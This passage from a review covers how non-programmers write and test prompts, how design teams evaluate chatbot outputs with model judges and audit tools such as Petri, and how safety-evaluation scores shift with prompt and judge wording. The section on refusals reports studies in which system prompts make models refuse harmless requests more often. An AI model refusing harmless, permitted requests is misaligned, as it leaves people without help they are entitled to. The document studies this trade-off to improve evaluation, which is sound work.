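| Gain from DALL-E 3, in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores) | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the gain due to the model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7.2%, not clearly above zero |
| Effect of hidden rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | No clear change |

Prompting may still be useful in creative work. The judge knew only the written description, so it could not reward a participant for getting the particular pine tree they had imagined. Someone with a definite logo in mind has a fixed target, much like someone copying a picture. The museum guide combines a fixed target, the limit of three short sentences, with the open-ended aim of being charming, which many different answers could meet.

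The hidden rewriting shows a risk for anyone who builds tools for non-programmers. GPT-4 typically added detail to the prompts, which hindered people who were trying to match something exactly. The rewriting reduced the advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, though people with rewritten prompts still did slightly better than the DALL-E 2 group. MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the first experiment, describes the 58% as a drop in performance rather than in that advantage.

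In the same article, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. His colleague Eaman Jahani adds that weaker performers benefited most from the newer model. According to the published analysis, the gap between weak and strong performers narrowed mainly because of the model itself. The researchers couldn't detect a difference in how much changed prompts helped the two groups.

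### A 45-minute lesson

The participants in those experiments learned by trial and error. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tried a lesson instead. Their trial covered 55 engineering students, most of them in their first year, who had each signed up for one of fifteen sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each session to a 45-minute lesson on prompting or one of equal length on reading Python code.

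Before and after the lesson, the students took a test of eight problems. Each problem showed a few inputs with the correct outputs, such as a list of numbers and the same list with the negative ones removed. The students had to work out the rule and describe it to a language model, which wrote a program. Software ran the program and checked the results. The problems had no written description that students could copy into the prompt.

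In the prompting lesson, students filled in a template with the input, the intended output, how to get from one to the other, and a worked example. They also practised considering awkward inputs, such as an empty list, and revising prompts that had failed.

Both groups initially scored a little under half the marks. The group that had the prompting lesson improved by 10.8 percentage points, and the other group by 1.1. After adjustment for programming experience and initial confidence, the prompting group's advantage was about three-quarters of a problem, with a 95% interval from just below zero to one and a half problems (p = 0.056). The lesson probably helped, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect. The prompting group had also practised on problems in the same format as the test, so some of its advantage may be familiarity. The lead researcher, who had designed the lesson, taught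 all the sessions.

Students' confidence rose far more than their scores. On questions about working with language models, confidence rose by 35.4 percentage points in the prompting group and 21.9 in the other group. The second figure is more troubling because those students had no lesson in prompting and their test scores barely changed. Some of their new confidence may have been justified, since one question asked how well they could judge a model's output and they had just learned to read code. Still, people's confidence in their prompting seems to be a poor guide to how well they prompt.

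Most non-programmers never ask for a Python function, and the trial doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other prompts. Part of the template would still suit the museum guide. Its worked example would serve as a demonstration, and a child who types only "poo" is an edge case for the guide, as an empty list is for a function.

### Predicting a chatbot's character

Programmers can catch a mistake when a program fails its test, but someone who makes a chatbot that flatters people too much may get no such signal. They might find out only after many conversations, if at all, so it would help if makers could predict the character that a system prompt will produce.

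Karny and colleagues tested this with 80 adults in the United States, who each wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that offers emotional support. Before chatting with it, they predicted how strongly it would show each of eight characteristics, including empathy, formality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each characteristic had an opposite, such as honesty for sycophancy, making sixteen traits in all. The researchers could analyse fifteen of these, and the participants' predictions differed systematically from the measured values on eleven.

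Those values came from inside the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait and its opposite, the researchers subtracted average internal signals as Bigelow and colleagues did for steering, but here the result served only to take a reading. The score for a new system prompt is

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where b is the list of numbers left after the subtraction, ‖b‖ is its length, and a is the list of signals at the last token of the system prompt. The score is high when the signals point in the direction of the trait. The software can calculate it before the chatbot has said anything.

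So the participants misjudged a reading of the model's internal state, which may differ from how the chatbot then behaved. To check the method, the researchers had another model write prompts that asked for each trait at five levels, and measured how closely the scores followed those levels. The R², which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, and a little under 0.6 for encouragement and sycophancy. It was only 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart would therefore be least reliable about whether a companion invents facts, one of the things its maker most needs to know.

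The figure of eleven out of fifteen has a further problem. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10, but they could not know what the researchers' scale counted as the maximum, which was the highest score reached by any of a set of artificial prompts. If a person's 8 for empathy meant "very kind", it needn't correspond to 80% of that maximum. Because the statistical test compared averages, a mismatch between the two scales could look like a misjudgement. The result is decent evidence that people's expectations differ from this measure for one small model, but weaker evidence that people misread their chatbots.

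The study also tested a remedy, a chart of the predicted traits. One randomly chosen group saw the chart before chatting, and the other saw only a list of definitions. Participants liked the chart and it significantly raised their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't change how often they revised their prompts.

That combination is worrying in a safety tool, especially where the predictions are unreliable. The set-up may partly explain the result. Participants had only ten minutes to chat, any change to the prompt erased the conversation, and those with the chart had to generate a new chart before continuing. The chart also showed which traits to expect, but not which words in the prompt were responsible.

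### Saying what one wants, noticing failure and finding its cause

The word "prompting" covers at least three skills, and someone can have one without the others.

The picture-copying experiment most directly measured the skill of saying what one wants. The target stayed on the screen beside the latest attempts, so participants could see their mistakes. Under those conditions, people from a wide range of jobs adapted to a new model in less than half an hour. An exhibition designer who knows what a good answer for an eight-year-old sounds like should be able to describe it about as well as a programmer, and perhaps better.

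Failures are harder to notice when the prompt has to serve other people. The designer sees only the conversations she tries herself, and the calculation above shows how easily she can miss a fault if she tries only a few. She also needs the right knowledge to notice some failures, such as the answer about the empty coffin. In the lesson trial, software found failures by checking every program, but the writer of a museum guide has no such software. BotDesigner gave its users a way to test their prompts, but they still didn't test systematically, as professional designers routinely do.

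People can struggle to fix a prompt even when they know it has failed. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning coders at three institutions as they wrote and edited prompts for programs. Although the problems matched their level and the software told them whether the code was correct, the students struggled both to write the prompts and to correct them. Tran and colleagues report that the students solved 57% of the problems, typically after several attempts, and that their revisions were ad hoc and based on mistaken ideas of how the model worked. They also cite later research suggesting that the information in a prompt matters more than its technical vocabulary, so when a prompt fails, missing information is often a more likely cause than clumsy wording.

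Suppose the museum guide frightens a child by comparing a mummy to someone in a sleeping bag. The cause might be the sample answer about the wrapped cat or the vague rule about not being frightening, or the comparison might be a rare accident. The designer could test the sample by asking the same question twenty times with it and twenty times without it. If the sleeping bag appears nine times with the sample and never without it, she has good reason to blame the sample. If she instead rewrites both the sample and the rule and then asks once, as many people would, she may fix the problem without learning what caused it, or wrongly believe that she has fixed it.

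Better tools could do some of the work of tracing how a prompt affects the output. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Malleable Prompting, a technique that turns phrases in a user's prompt into on-screen controls. In a request for a funny blog post in three paragraphs with a table, "funny" becomes a slider, "three paragraphs" a counter and the table an on-off switch. As the model writes, the software adjusts the probabilities of the next token according to the settings. It also tracks which control affected which words, so a user can point at "funny" and see the phrases it influenced.

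The sliders help people show how much of something they want, which is awkward to put into words ("less formal, but not that informal"). The highlighting helps them find the cause. In a test with 12 participants, people came closer to the requested style than with written prompts alone, and they found the technique easier to control and understand. The tasks supplied the target, so the study provides little evidence about people who haven't yet decided what they want. The technique also explains only one piece of writing at a time, whereas the maker of a chatbot needs to know how a prompt change will affect hundreds of conversations.

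## How do designers use prompts to shape a product and to test it?

A product designer turns a user need into an instruction, tries it on varied inputs, judges the outputs, revises the wording, and keeps the inputs that failed as tests for the next version. Writing and trying a prompt takes little more than a text box. Even in experienced teams, most of the effort goes into judging the outputs well and working out what to change after a bad result.

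### From a user need to an instruction

In 2023, many designers couldn't try out the prompts their own products depended on. That summer, Feng, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 12 designers working on products with language models at a large technology company (*CANVIL*, 2025). One wanted to see how summaries of 50, 100 and 150 characters would look, and had to ask engineers to run the test and send back the results. Another said such an exchange could take a couple of weeks. Some didn't know who wrote the prompts and assumed engineers did.

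One designer noticed during testing that the model didn't understand the acronyms its users would type, and suggested adding a glossary to the system prompt. Another wanted the model in an entertainment system to sound enthusiastic. Feng and colleagues point out that whether the replies are enthusiastic is a separate question from whether enthusiasm makes the product better to use. Similarly, the museum guide could follow every rule in its prompt and still bore the children.

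The researchers then built Canvil, a card inside Figma, a program many teams use to draw screens. The card divides a system prompt into five fields: the model's role and tone, its audience, the steps it should follow, its response to sensitive or off-topic requests, and sample inputs with outputs. A designer can type a test question on the card or have the software put the model's answer directly into the screen design. She can also copy the card, change one field and compare the results.

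Seventeen designers in six groups had 40 minutes to use prompts to design a planner that suggests three-course meals from the ingredients a user has at home. They had to design for at least two of three audiences: the west coast of the United States, Turkey and India. The designers could write some of these audiences' needs directly as instructions. One told the model to use Indian terms, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. Another wrote a rule for the Turkish audience to exclude pork and alcohol and suggest suitable meals for before dawn and after dusk during Ramadan.

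The model's output also changed the designs. One participant couldn't get the right amount of detail through instructions alone, so they added a box where users could say how detailed the recipe should be. Another kept revising the prompt until the answers were short enough to scroll through comfortably.

The study shows that designers can do this work after a short demonstration, in a program they already know. No real users tried their meal planners, so we don't know whether the planners were any good. Participants found it hard to tell how each field affected the answers or how much to write in it. Feng and colleagues compare this kind of prompting to a rough prototype, a low-effort way to find out what to build. They expect that engineers will still have to connect the model to outside data, and that a finished product will need a formal evaluation across the range of things users might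 type.

### How teams judge the outputs

In early 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, in fields from healthcare to car voice systems (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). They count four designers in the group, although their participant table lists three. They identified ten practices from the interviews.

| Practice | People | Example |
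|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts and noting what feels wrong |
| User feedback | 17 | Watching people think aloud as they use the product |
| Work with domain experts | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | A model judge comparing answers with source documents |
| Defining criteria | 14 | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" |
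| Choosing measures | 14 | Picking one number that colleagues will understand |
| Making methods reusable | 11 | Tying each test to a product requirement |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | A workshop to settle what people mean by quality |
| Documenting methods | 6 | A shared library of prompts |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Getting involved before the product is nearly finished |

Some teams consulted public benchmarks to choose a model, but none ran a comprehensive set of them on its product. User ratings were often too crude. A participant who worked on legal research said that a thumbs-down couldn't show which of several possible mistakes had occurred. Teams learned more by watching users. In one session, the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff took this for a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted.

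Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual checks suit the technology, whereas earlier studies treated teams' reliance on them as a problem for better metrics to solve. Replies vary between attempts, users can reasonably disagree about what is good, and a team often has no correct answer to compare with, so someone has to read outputs to find out which qualities matter. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud and scored each one in a huge spreadsheet. She still described the result as "based on vibes". A data scientist used informal checks to decide what to look for, then used different prompts and models to generate a larger batch of outputs for users to rate.

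This is a good reason to use informal checks to discover criteria, but a weak one for using them to measure how often a product fails, because a few manual tries will usually miss a rare fault. The evidence is also practitioners' accounts of their own work, and nobody measured what their informal checks missed.

### A bad result with several possible causes

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team asked a varied group of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism, which hadn't occurred to them. But nobody can tell from the word "patronising" whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Numbers can be just as unhelpful. One designer explained that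 a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if you don't know what caused it.

This is difficult partly because a product has several components. In many products, software first searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the context window, a step called retrieval. Suppose the museum guide now searches the curator's object list but still tells a child that the empty coffin has a body in it. The search may have returned the wrong record. If it returned the right one, the model may have left out the fact that the coffin is empty to keep to the three short sentences the prompt requires, or it may have misread the record.

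The designer could narrow this down by pasting the right record into the window. If the guide now answers correctly, the search is the likely cause. If it doesn't, she can leave the record in place and simplify the prompt, then try the same text with another model. She would have to repeat each test several times. Real products have more parts than this, and one participant described faults that came from six parts in combination.

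Better diagnosis wouldn't have helped every team. One participant measured groundedness (how well the source documents support an answer) and asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5. They offered to monitor trends, but nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant said that teams launch products with known faults when an evaluation comes too late.

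Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three remedies, based on the teams that coped best and on related research:

- **Plan the evaluation along with the product.** For each component, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice the failure and what it could adjust. One participant began with outcomes he wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which one the product had missed.
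- **Keep a record of what people notice.** This could be a shared log and a half-hour weekly meeting, with domain experts explaining why an answer fails as well as marking it wrong.
- **Change one thing at a time.** The team records each change, its date and effect, and whether they kept it.

These habits are sensible, but the study didn't test whether they close the gap. Testing each change separately can also mislead a team when components interact, as participants said they do. If a new prompt works well only on a new model, and the new model is no better with the old prompt, the team will reject both changes.

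### Growing the tests with the prompt

When the fault does lie in the prompt, designers can rerun a saved set of failures to check whether a revision has fixed it and whether anything else has broken. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, found that the five practitioners they interviewed rarely had time for this. One described three developers typing about a hundred queries in a session and settling on the prompt if the results looked good. Another said human review of each version was practical only about once a month.

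Lee and Kahng built a system in which the prompt and its tests develop together. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

1. A model reads the chatbot's prompt and writes questions that the chatbot may handle badly. One asks how to manage a credit score while preparing for job applications.
2. The user marks the chatbot's answer as correct or incorrect. If the chatbot refused because the question mentioned jobs, the user might give the reason that it should answer credit questions in any context.
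3. The system writes three similar questions, and the user labels those answers too, to see whether the reason applies beyond the first case.
4. The system suggests a revision to the prompt, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. The new prompt runs on every saved case. A model judge gives each answer a provisional mark, using the user's earlier labels as demonstrations, and the user can overrule it.

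Sixteen people tried this system and a plainer editor, with up to ten minutes for each. They wrote moderation rules for a student forum and a restaurant review site. Afterwards they labelled 20 real posts from each kind of site as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers checked whether a model following their prompt made the same decisions. The measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

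When a model is meant to catch problematic posts, TP is the number of them it flags, FP the number of harmless posts it flags, and FN the number of problematic posts it misses. If someone considers eight posts problematic and the model flags five of them along with three harmless ones, the score is 10 / (10 + 3 + 3), or about 0.63.

| | Full system | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
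| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Final prompts with a concrete example | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Average number of saved prompt versions | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Average F1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The difference in F1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), but its cause is less clear. Unlike the plain editor, the full system also suggested wording for the prompt, so some of the benefit may come from those suggestions rather than the tests. A simulation with artificial users who followed fixed rules provides some evidence about the cause. A version without the reasons and the similar questions raised accuracy from 40% to only 43% in one round, while the full version reached 50%. In a longer simulation, accuracy levelled off at about 59% after eight rounds, so a growing test set doesn't guarantee a good prompt.

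All 16 participants had taken a university course in AI or had equivalent experience, so the results may not apply to an exhibition designer. The method also deals only with the prompt, so if the museum's search returns the wrong record, adding a rule to the guide's instructions won't fix it.

The pass rate also doesn't measure how often the prompt will fail with real visitors. Because the system looks for hard cases, a prompt that fails 10% of them may fail much less often in the gallery. It may also have a common fault that none of the saved cases covers. To estimate how often children will meet a problem, the designer needs a separate sample of ordinary questions from the gallery.

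### How a model judge is built

Rerunning hundreds of test cases after every prompt edit produces more answers than a curator or teacher has time to read. A model can judge them all, following instructions that a non-programmer can write.

Suppose a primary-school teacher is helping the designer test whether the guide frightens children. "Not frightening" is too vague to score consistently. She reads a few dozen answers, picks out the ones that bother her and works out what they have in common. From her notes, the designer writes a scoring instruction:

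> Read the child's question and the guide's answer. Mark the answer 1 if it invites the child to imagine themselves, a relative or a pet being dead, or if it describes injury or decay in detail. Otherwise mark it 0. Simply saying that someone died is a 0. First quote the words that decided your mark, then give the mark.

For each test, software adds the question and the answer below this instruction and sends everything to the judge. The quotation gives the teacher something to check. One participant interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues likewise found a judge's specific examples of strengths and weaknesses more useful than its numerical scores.

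The teacher then marks 100 answers herself without seeing the judge's marks. Raw agreement can be a misleading way to compare the two. If she finds ten frightening answers, a judge that marks every answer 0 agrees with her 90% of the time and catches none of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

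For the judge that always outputs 0, the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Now suppose a better judge flags twelve answers, seven of them correctly. It agrees with the teacher on 92 answers out of 100, only two more than before. But the agreement expected by chance is now 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88, or 0.804, so kappa rises to (0.92 − 0.804) / 0.196, or about 0.59. The judge still misses three of the ten frightening answers, and the designer has to decide whether she can accept that.

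She can now read the disagreements and revise the instruction. Because she has fitted the new wording to those 100 answers, its agreement on them is weak evidence of how it will do on others. She needs a new set of labeled answers for the final check.

### Domain experts as authors of the tests

Real teams find it hard to follow this procedure in full. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 12 weeks a researcher spent with a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were consultants, researchers and professors who knew about teaching.

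The developers first drafted criteria from guidance they found online, but decided they were too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft in a shared document and compared the chatbot's answers with the judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scale or added context. The project manager hoped the experts could raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but this improvement was not measured.

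Several experts lost track of what they were assessing, because a model was scoring the chatbot while they were supposed to be improving the model's criteria. The experts also couldn't rerun the scoring after an edit to see whether the scores changed, so most of their changes were small. One expert asked for a session in which they could alter a description and immediately see the new rating.

The team then asked experts to score whole conversations so it could compare their ratings with the judge's. The experts found this too tedious, so the developers took over, confident they had learned how the experts would judge. They tried different judge prompts until the judge's rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. Some of the "human" labels were now developers' guesses at an expert's opinion, and a judge that agrees closely with such labels can repeat the developers' misunderstandings.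 The technical lead also complained that scores could change when he added something to the judge's prompt.

The team tended to drop a criterion if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. Dropping it is reasonable when choosing a model, but risky when trying to keep a product safe. Even if every version of the museum guide passes the test of never asking for a child's address, the designer should still run that test after each change.

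Szymanski and colleagues also found that experts had mixed feelings about contributing. They trusted the university and enjoyed learning about AI, but one felt they were giving away "tips and tricks" to something that might take their job. A team that depends on experts for its criteria should tell them how it will use their work and allow for the hours of reading it requires.

### When people change their standards

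Shankar and colleagues found that people work out their criteria partly by looking at outputs, and they called the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift". For example, a teacher who has read fifty answers may no longer agree with her first ten marks. She might start by marking down any mention of a dead body, but after reading several evasive answers that leave children more confused, she may decide that a plain "yes" is kinder.

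Drift can be a sign of learning. A participant in Lee and Kahng's study said ambiguous cases had made them consider more detailed criteria. But drift undermines the comparison between a judge and its human labels. If the teacher's early marks follow one standard and her late marks another, no judge can match both, and a low kappa may reflect her change of mind. The designer can check by asking her to mark some of the early answers again without seeing her old marks. If the new marks differ from the old in a consistent direction, the instruction needs updating and the early labels need replacing, but if they differ at random, the criterion is probably still too vague.

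One response is to base the criteria on the data from the start. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) present Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of texts. Their main example is a set of simulated patients from a mass casualty exercise. GPT-4.1 gave the highest severity score, 4, to both a girl with no pulse and a child who was breathing, had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians gave the girl a 4 and the other child a 2. An ordinary model judge scores each record alone, so it can't detect that it has given two such different patients the same score.

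Attune scores records by comparing them in pairs. It then derives criteria and rules that account for the scores and shows them to the user. A clinician can drag a patient to another score, edit a rule or explain a correction in a chat, and Attune turns each change into a constraint on the next round of scoring. She can also record her own scores for some patients, and Attune tracks how closely its scores match hers.

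The design addresses complaints from 12 practitioners who tried an earlier prototype that relied on written feedback. One complained that the same prompt produced different spreads of scores. Another wanted a fixed rule capping the score at 5 for essays under 5,000 characters, which the prototype could not enforce.

Chopra and colleagues report that Attune was more accurate and easier to steer than scoring by prompt on three datasets. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation also tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. Their quick trust is a mixed result, because an expert can accept a neat rule before checking enough cases. Comparison works well for judging which of two patients needs care more urgently or which of two answers is more charming. It works less well for fixed limits, since an answer that asks for a child's address is unacceptable even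 if all the others are worse.

### Testing prompts and models in combination

In many teams, the prompts, outputs and ratings sit in separate files, so it is hard to trace a bad answer back to the version that produced it. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps them together. Experts and developers write prompts in a shared editor. The platform then runs every chosen prompt on every chosen model and test item, so two prompts, two models and 50 email conversations give 200 outputs. People and model judges rate these without being shown which prompt or model produced them, and the platform calculates how well the raters agree.

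Testing every combination of prompt and model shows when a new prompt improves answers only on the new model. Suppose the museum's old prompt gets 60% good answers on either model, while the new prompt gets 60% on the old model and 85% on the new one. Testing all four combinations would reveal that improvement. The number of tests grows quickly as the team adds options, and the results can't isolate the effect of retrieval unless the team varies the retrieved passages too.

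A project on email counselling used this approach to find out how small a model could be and still do the job. Five professionals and a model judge rated 253 subject lines from 11 models. Six domain experts and three developers told Steigerwald and colleagues that the platform saved time and made collaboration easier. The experts said they could write prompts and run evaluations without outside guidance. The study did not include a comparison team using ordinary documents and spreadsheets, so the size of any time saving is unknown.

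### From a plain-language scenario to a whole conversation

LLARS currently focuses on single replies, but many failures appear only later in a conversation. A child might spend ten minutes trying to make the museum guide swear, then mention that he can't find his mother. The designer needs to know whether the guide would still send him to a member of staff, which she can't learn by testing questions separately.

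Audit tools can generate such conversations from a written scenario. One well-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. The person running the test describes a situation and what to look for. A model called the auditor then plans the test and plays the user, choosing each message in response to the tested model's last reply. It can also invent the results of searches and other tools, or return to an earlier point and try a different approach. When the conversation ends, a model judge reads the whole transcript and scores it against criteria written in plain language.

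The designer could write the scenario about the lost boy, and the teacher could write the criterion that the guide must direct him to someone in a red shirt in its next reply. Both should read some of the transcripts as well as the scores. The auditor imitates a bored ten-year-old based on its training, and it may write longer and tidier messages than a real child would. If it never types "poo", the audit omits one of the inputs the guide is most likely to receive.

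Before the first conversation, an engineer still has to install Petri, which is a Python package, arrange paid access to the models, and set limits on length and cost. Connecting the real product takes more work. By default, the auditor makes up the tested model's setting, including any system prompt and tools. The designer can supply her own system prompt, but the test would still leave out the museum's search software and any filters on the guide's answers. To test whether the guide will tell the boy that the empty coffin has a body in it, an engineer has to connect the audit to that search software.

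## How far does an evaluation's result depend on the wording of its prompts?

Suppose the museum's designer runs two hundred children's questions through her guide, and the model judge marks 6% of the answers as frightening. A month later, after adding a sentence to the guide's system prompt and editing the judge's instruction, she repeats the test and gets 11%. The guide may have become more frightening, the judge may have become stricter, or the second batch of answers may have been worse by chance.

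If she kept the first batch of answers, she can find out by changing one thing at a time.

| What she does | What a change in the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Runs the old judge prompt on the saved answers again | The judge's own randomness |
| Runs the new judge prompt on the saved answers | The judge's wording, plus its randomness |
| Generates new answers with the old system prompt and scores them with the old judge prompt | Random sampling of answers, plus the judge's randomness |
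| Generates new answers with the new system prompt and scores them with the old judge prompt | The new system prompt, plus both kinds of randomness |

A tester can blame a new system prompt for a change in results only if that change is clearly larger than the differences she gets by repeating the test with nothing changed.

### Better judgement or just more refusals

Suppose the sentence she added was "If you are unsure about a question, send the child to a member of staff." The guide now turns away more questions that it shouldn't answer, such as where a child could hide until closing time, but also more that it should, such as how the embalmers got the brain out. A test made up only of questions it shouldn't answer would show an improvement.

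Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these effects. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. Two measures follow:

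d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Discriminability, d′, is high when a model refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures the model's reluctance to refuse any request, so a lower c means it refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
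| New prompt that increases all refusals | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| New prompt that improves discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

With either new prompt, the model refuses 90% of the harmful requests, but one prompt achieves this only by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. A designer needs harmless questions in her test to tell the two prompts apart.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these measures on 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones added when it applied, and the clearest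 also added what to do in doubtful cases. To analyze refusals, they gave ten open models the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

The kind of prompt affected the criterion much more than discriminability. The researchers report partial eta squared, which is

variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d′ |
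|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.188 | 0.014, not clearly above zero |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under prompts that put answering first. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.302 with refusal first and 0.553 with answering first. At those averages, a model with the study's average d′ of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with refusal first, compared with 74% and 4% with answering first. d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, differed only slightly between kinds of prompt, and the direction of the difference varied from model to model.

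Clearer prompts also led to more refusals without reliably improving discrimination. Part of the increase in refusals may come from what the clearer prompts contained. The vague prompts about answering directly never mention refusing, while the versions with a fallback include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests.

The measure of discriminability, d′, is also limited because it counts every response except a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that answers a harmful request with a cautious question gets no credit. Prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of such questions from 32% to 47% of all responses, which may be one reason d′ was slightly lower with those prompts.

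The evidence about leading commercial models is limited. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the kind of prompt still affected the criterion more (0.215) than discriminability (0.060), but only eight of those requests were unsafe. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. Its labels matched those of one human rater on 72 of 105 responses. It agreed on 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help (a limited answer or a safe alternative to an unsafe request). The finding about refusals is therefore more reliable than the findings about subtler responses.

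### Typos, spacing and paraphrase

Those system prompts asked for different behaviour, so the results could be expected to change. A score can also change when only the form of a request differs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, cites an early study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes shifted the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. The same study found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, which is a better guide to the usual effect than the extreme case.

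Some of this variation comes from the scoring. If a test expects the single letter "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", rigid software may count a correct answer as wrong. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 outputs from four models and found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether the software could read the answer.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on standard exam-style questions altered with typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, added context or paraphrasing. A model judge and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and found that nearly all still contained the information needed to answer. For each type of change, the researchers used the version that lowered accuracy most. The table shows that loss in percentage points, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice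 questions.

| | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the worst version exaggerates the losses somewhat, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below the original even if the changes have no effect. Still, every model in the table lost more from damaged words than from a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy style may have made some questions easier. The museum's young visitors will type misspellings such as "mumy" and "sarcofagus", so the designer should test questions exactly as children typed them.

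Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the question. If p is the share of versions of a question that a model gets right, the calculation is

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

Suppose two models each get half their answers right. A question's form accounts for none of the variance in correctness if a model gets the same questions right in every version, and for all of it if the model gets each question right in exactly half the versions. In the study, form accounted for about half the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of its form from random variation.

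Small shifts matter most when two models have similar scores. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes any change of order, even a swap between two nearly tied models.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

Using a model judge instead of rigid scoring software can reduce the effect of an answer's format, because the judge can recognise "The answer is B" as correct. But the judge also follows a written instruction, and the wording of that instruction can affect the score.

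Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers fixed and varied only the prompt given to the model that judged them. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked every answer as harmful or not harmful under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information that someone could act on to carry out the harmful behaviour. Some told the judge to check an answer claim by claim, and others to assess it as a whole. Some gave the judge the role of an expert. Each combination of these instructions came in three wordings.

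The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers never changed. Rewording within a single combination changed the share by up to 20 percentage points. One set of wordings, which called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" in its expert versions, gave DeepSeek a higher rate than the other wordings in all four combinations. A larger set of requests won't average out this kind of shift, because it pushes many verdicts in the same direction.

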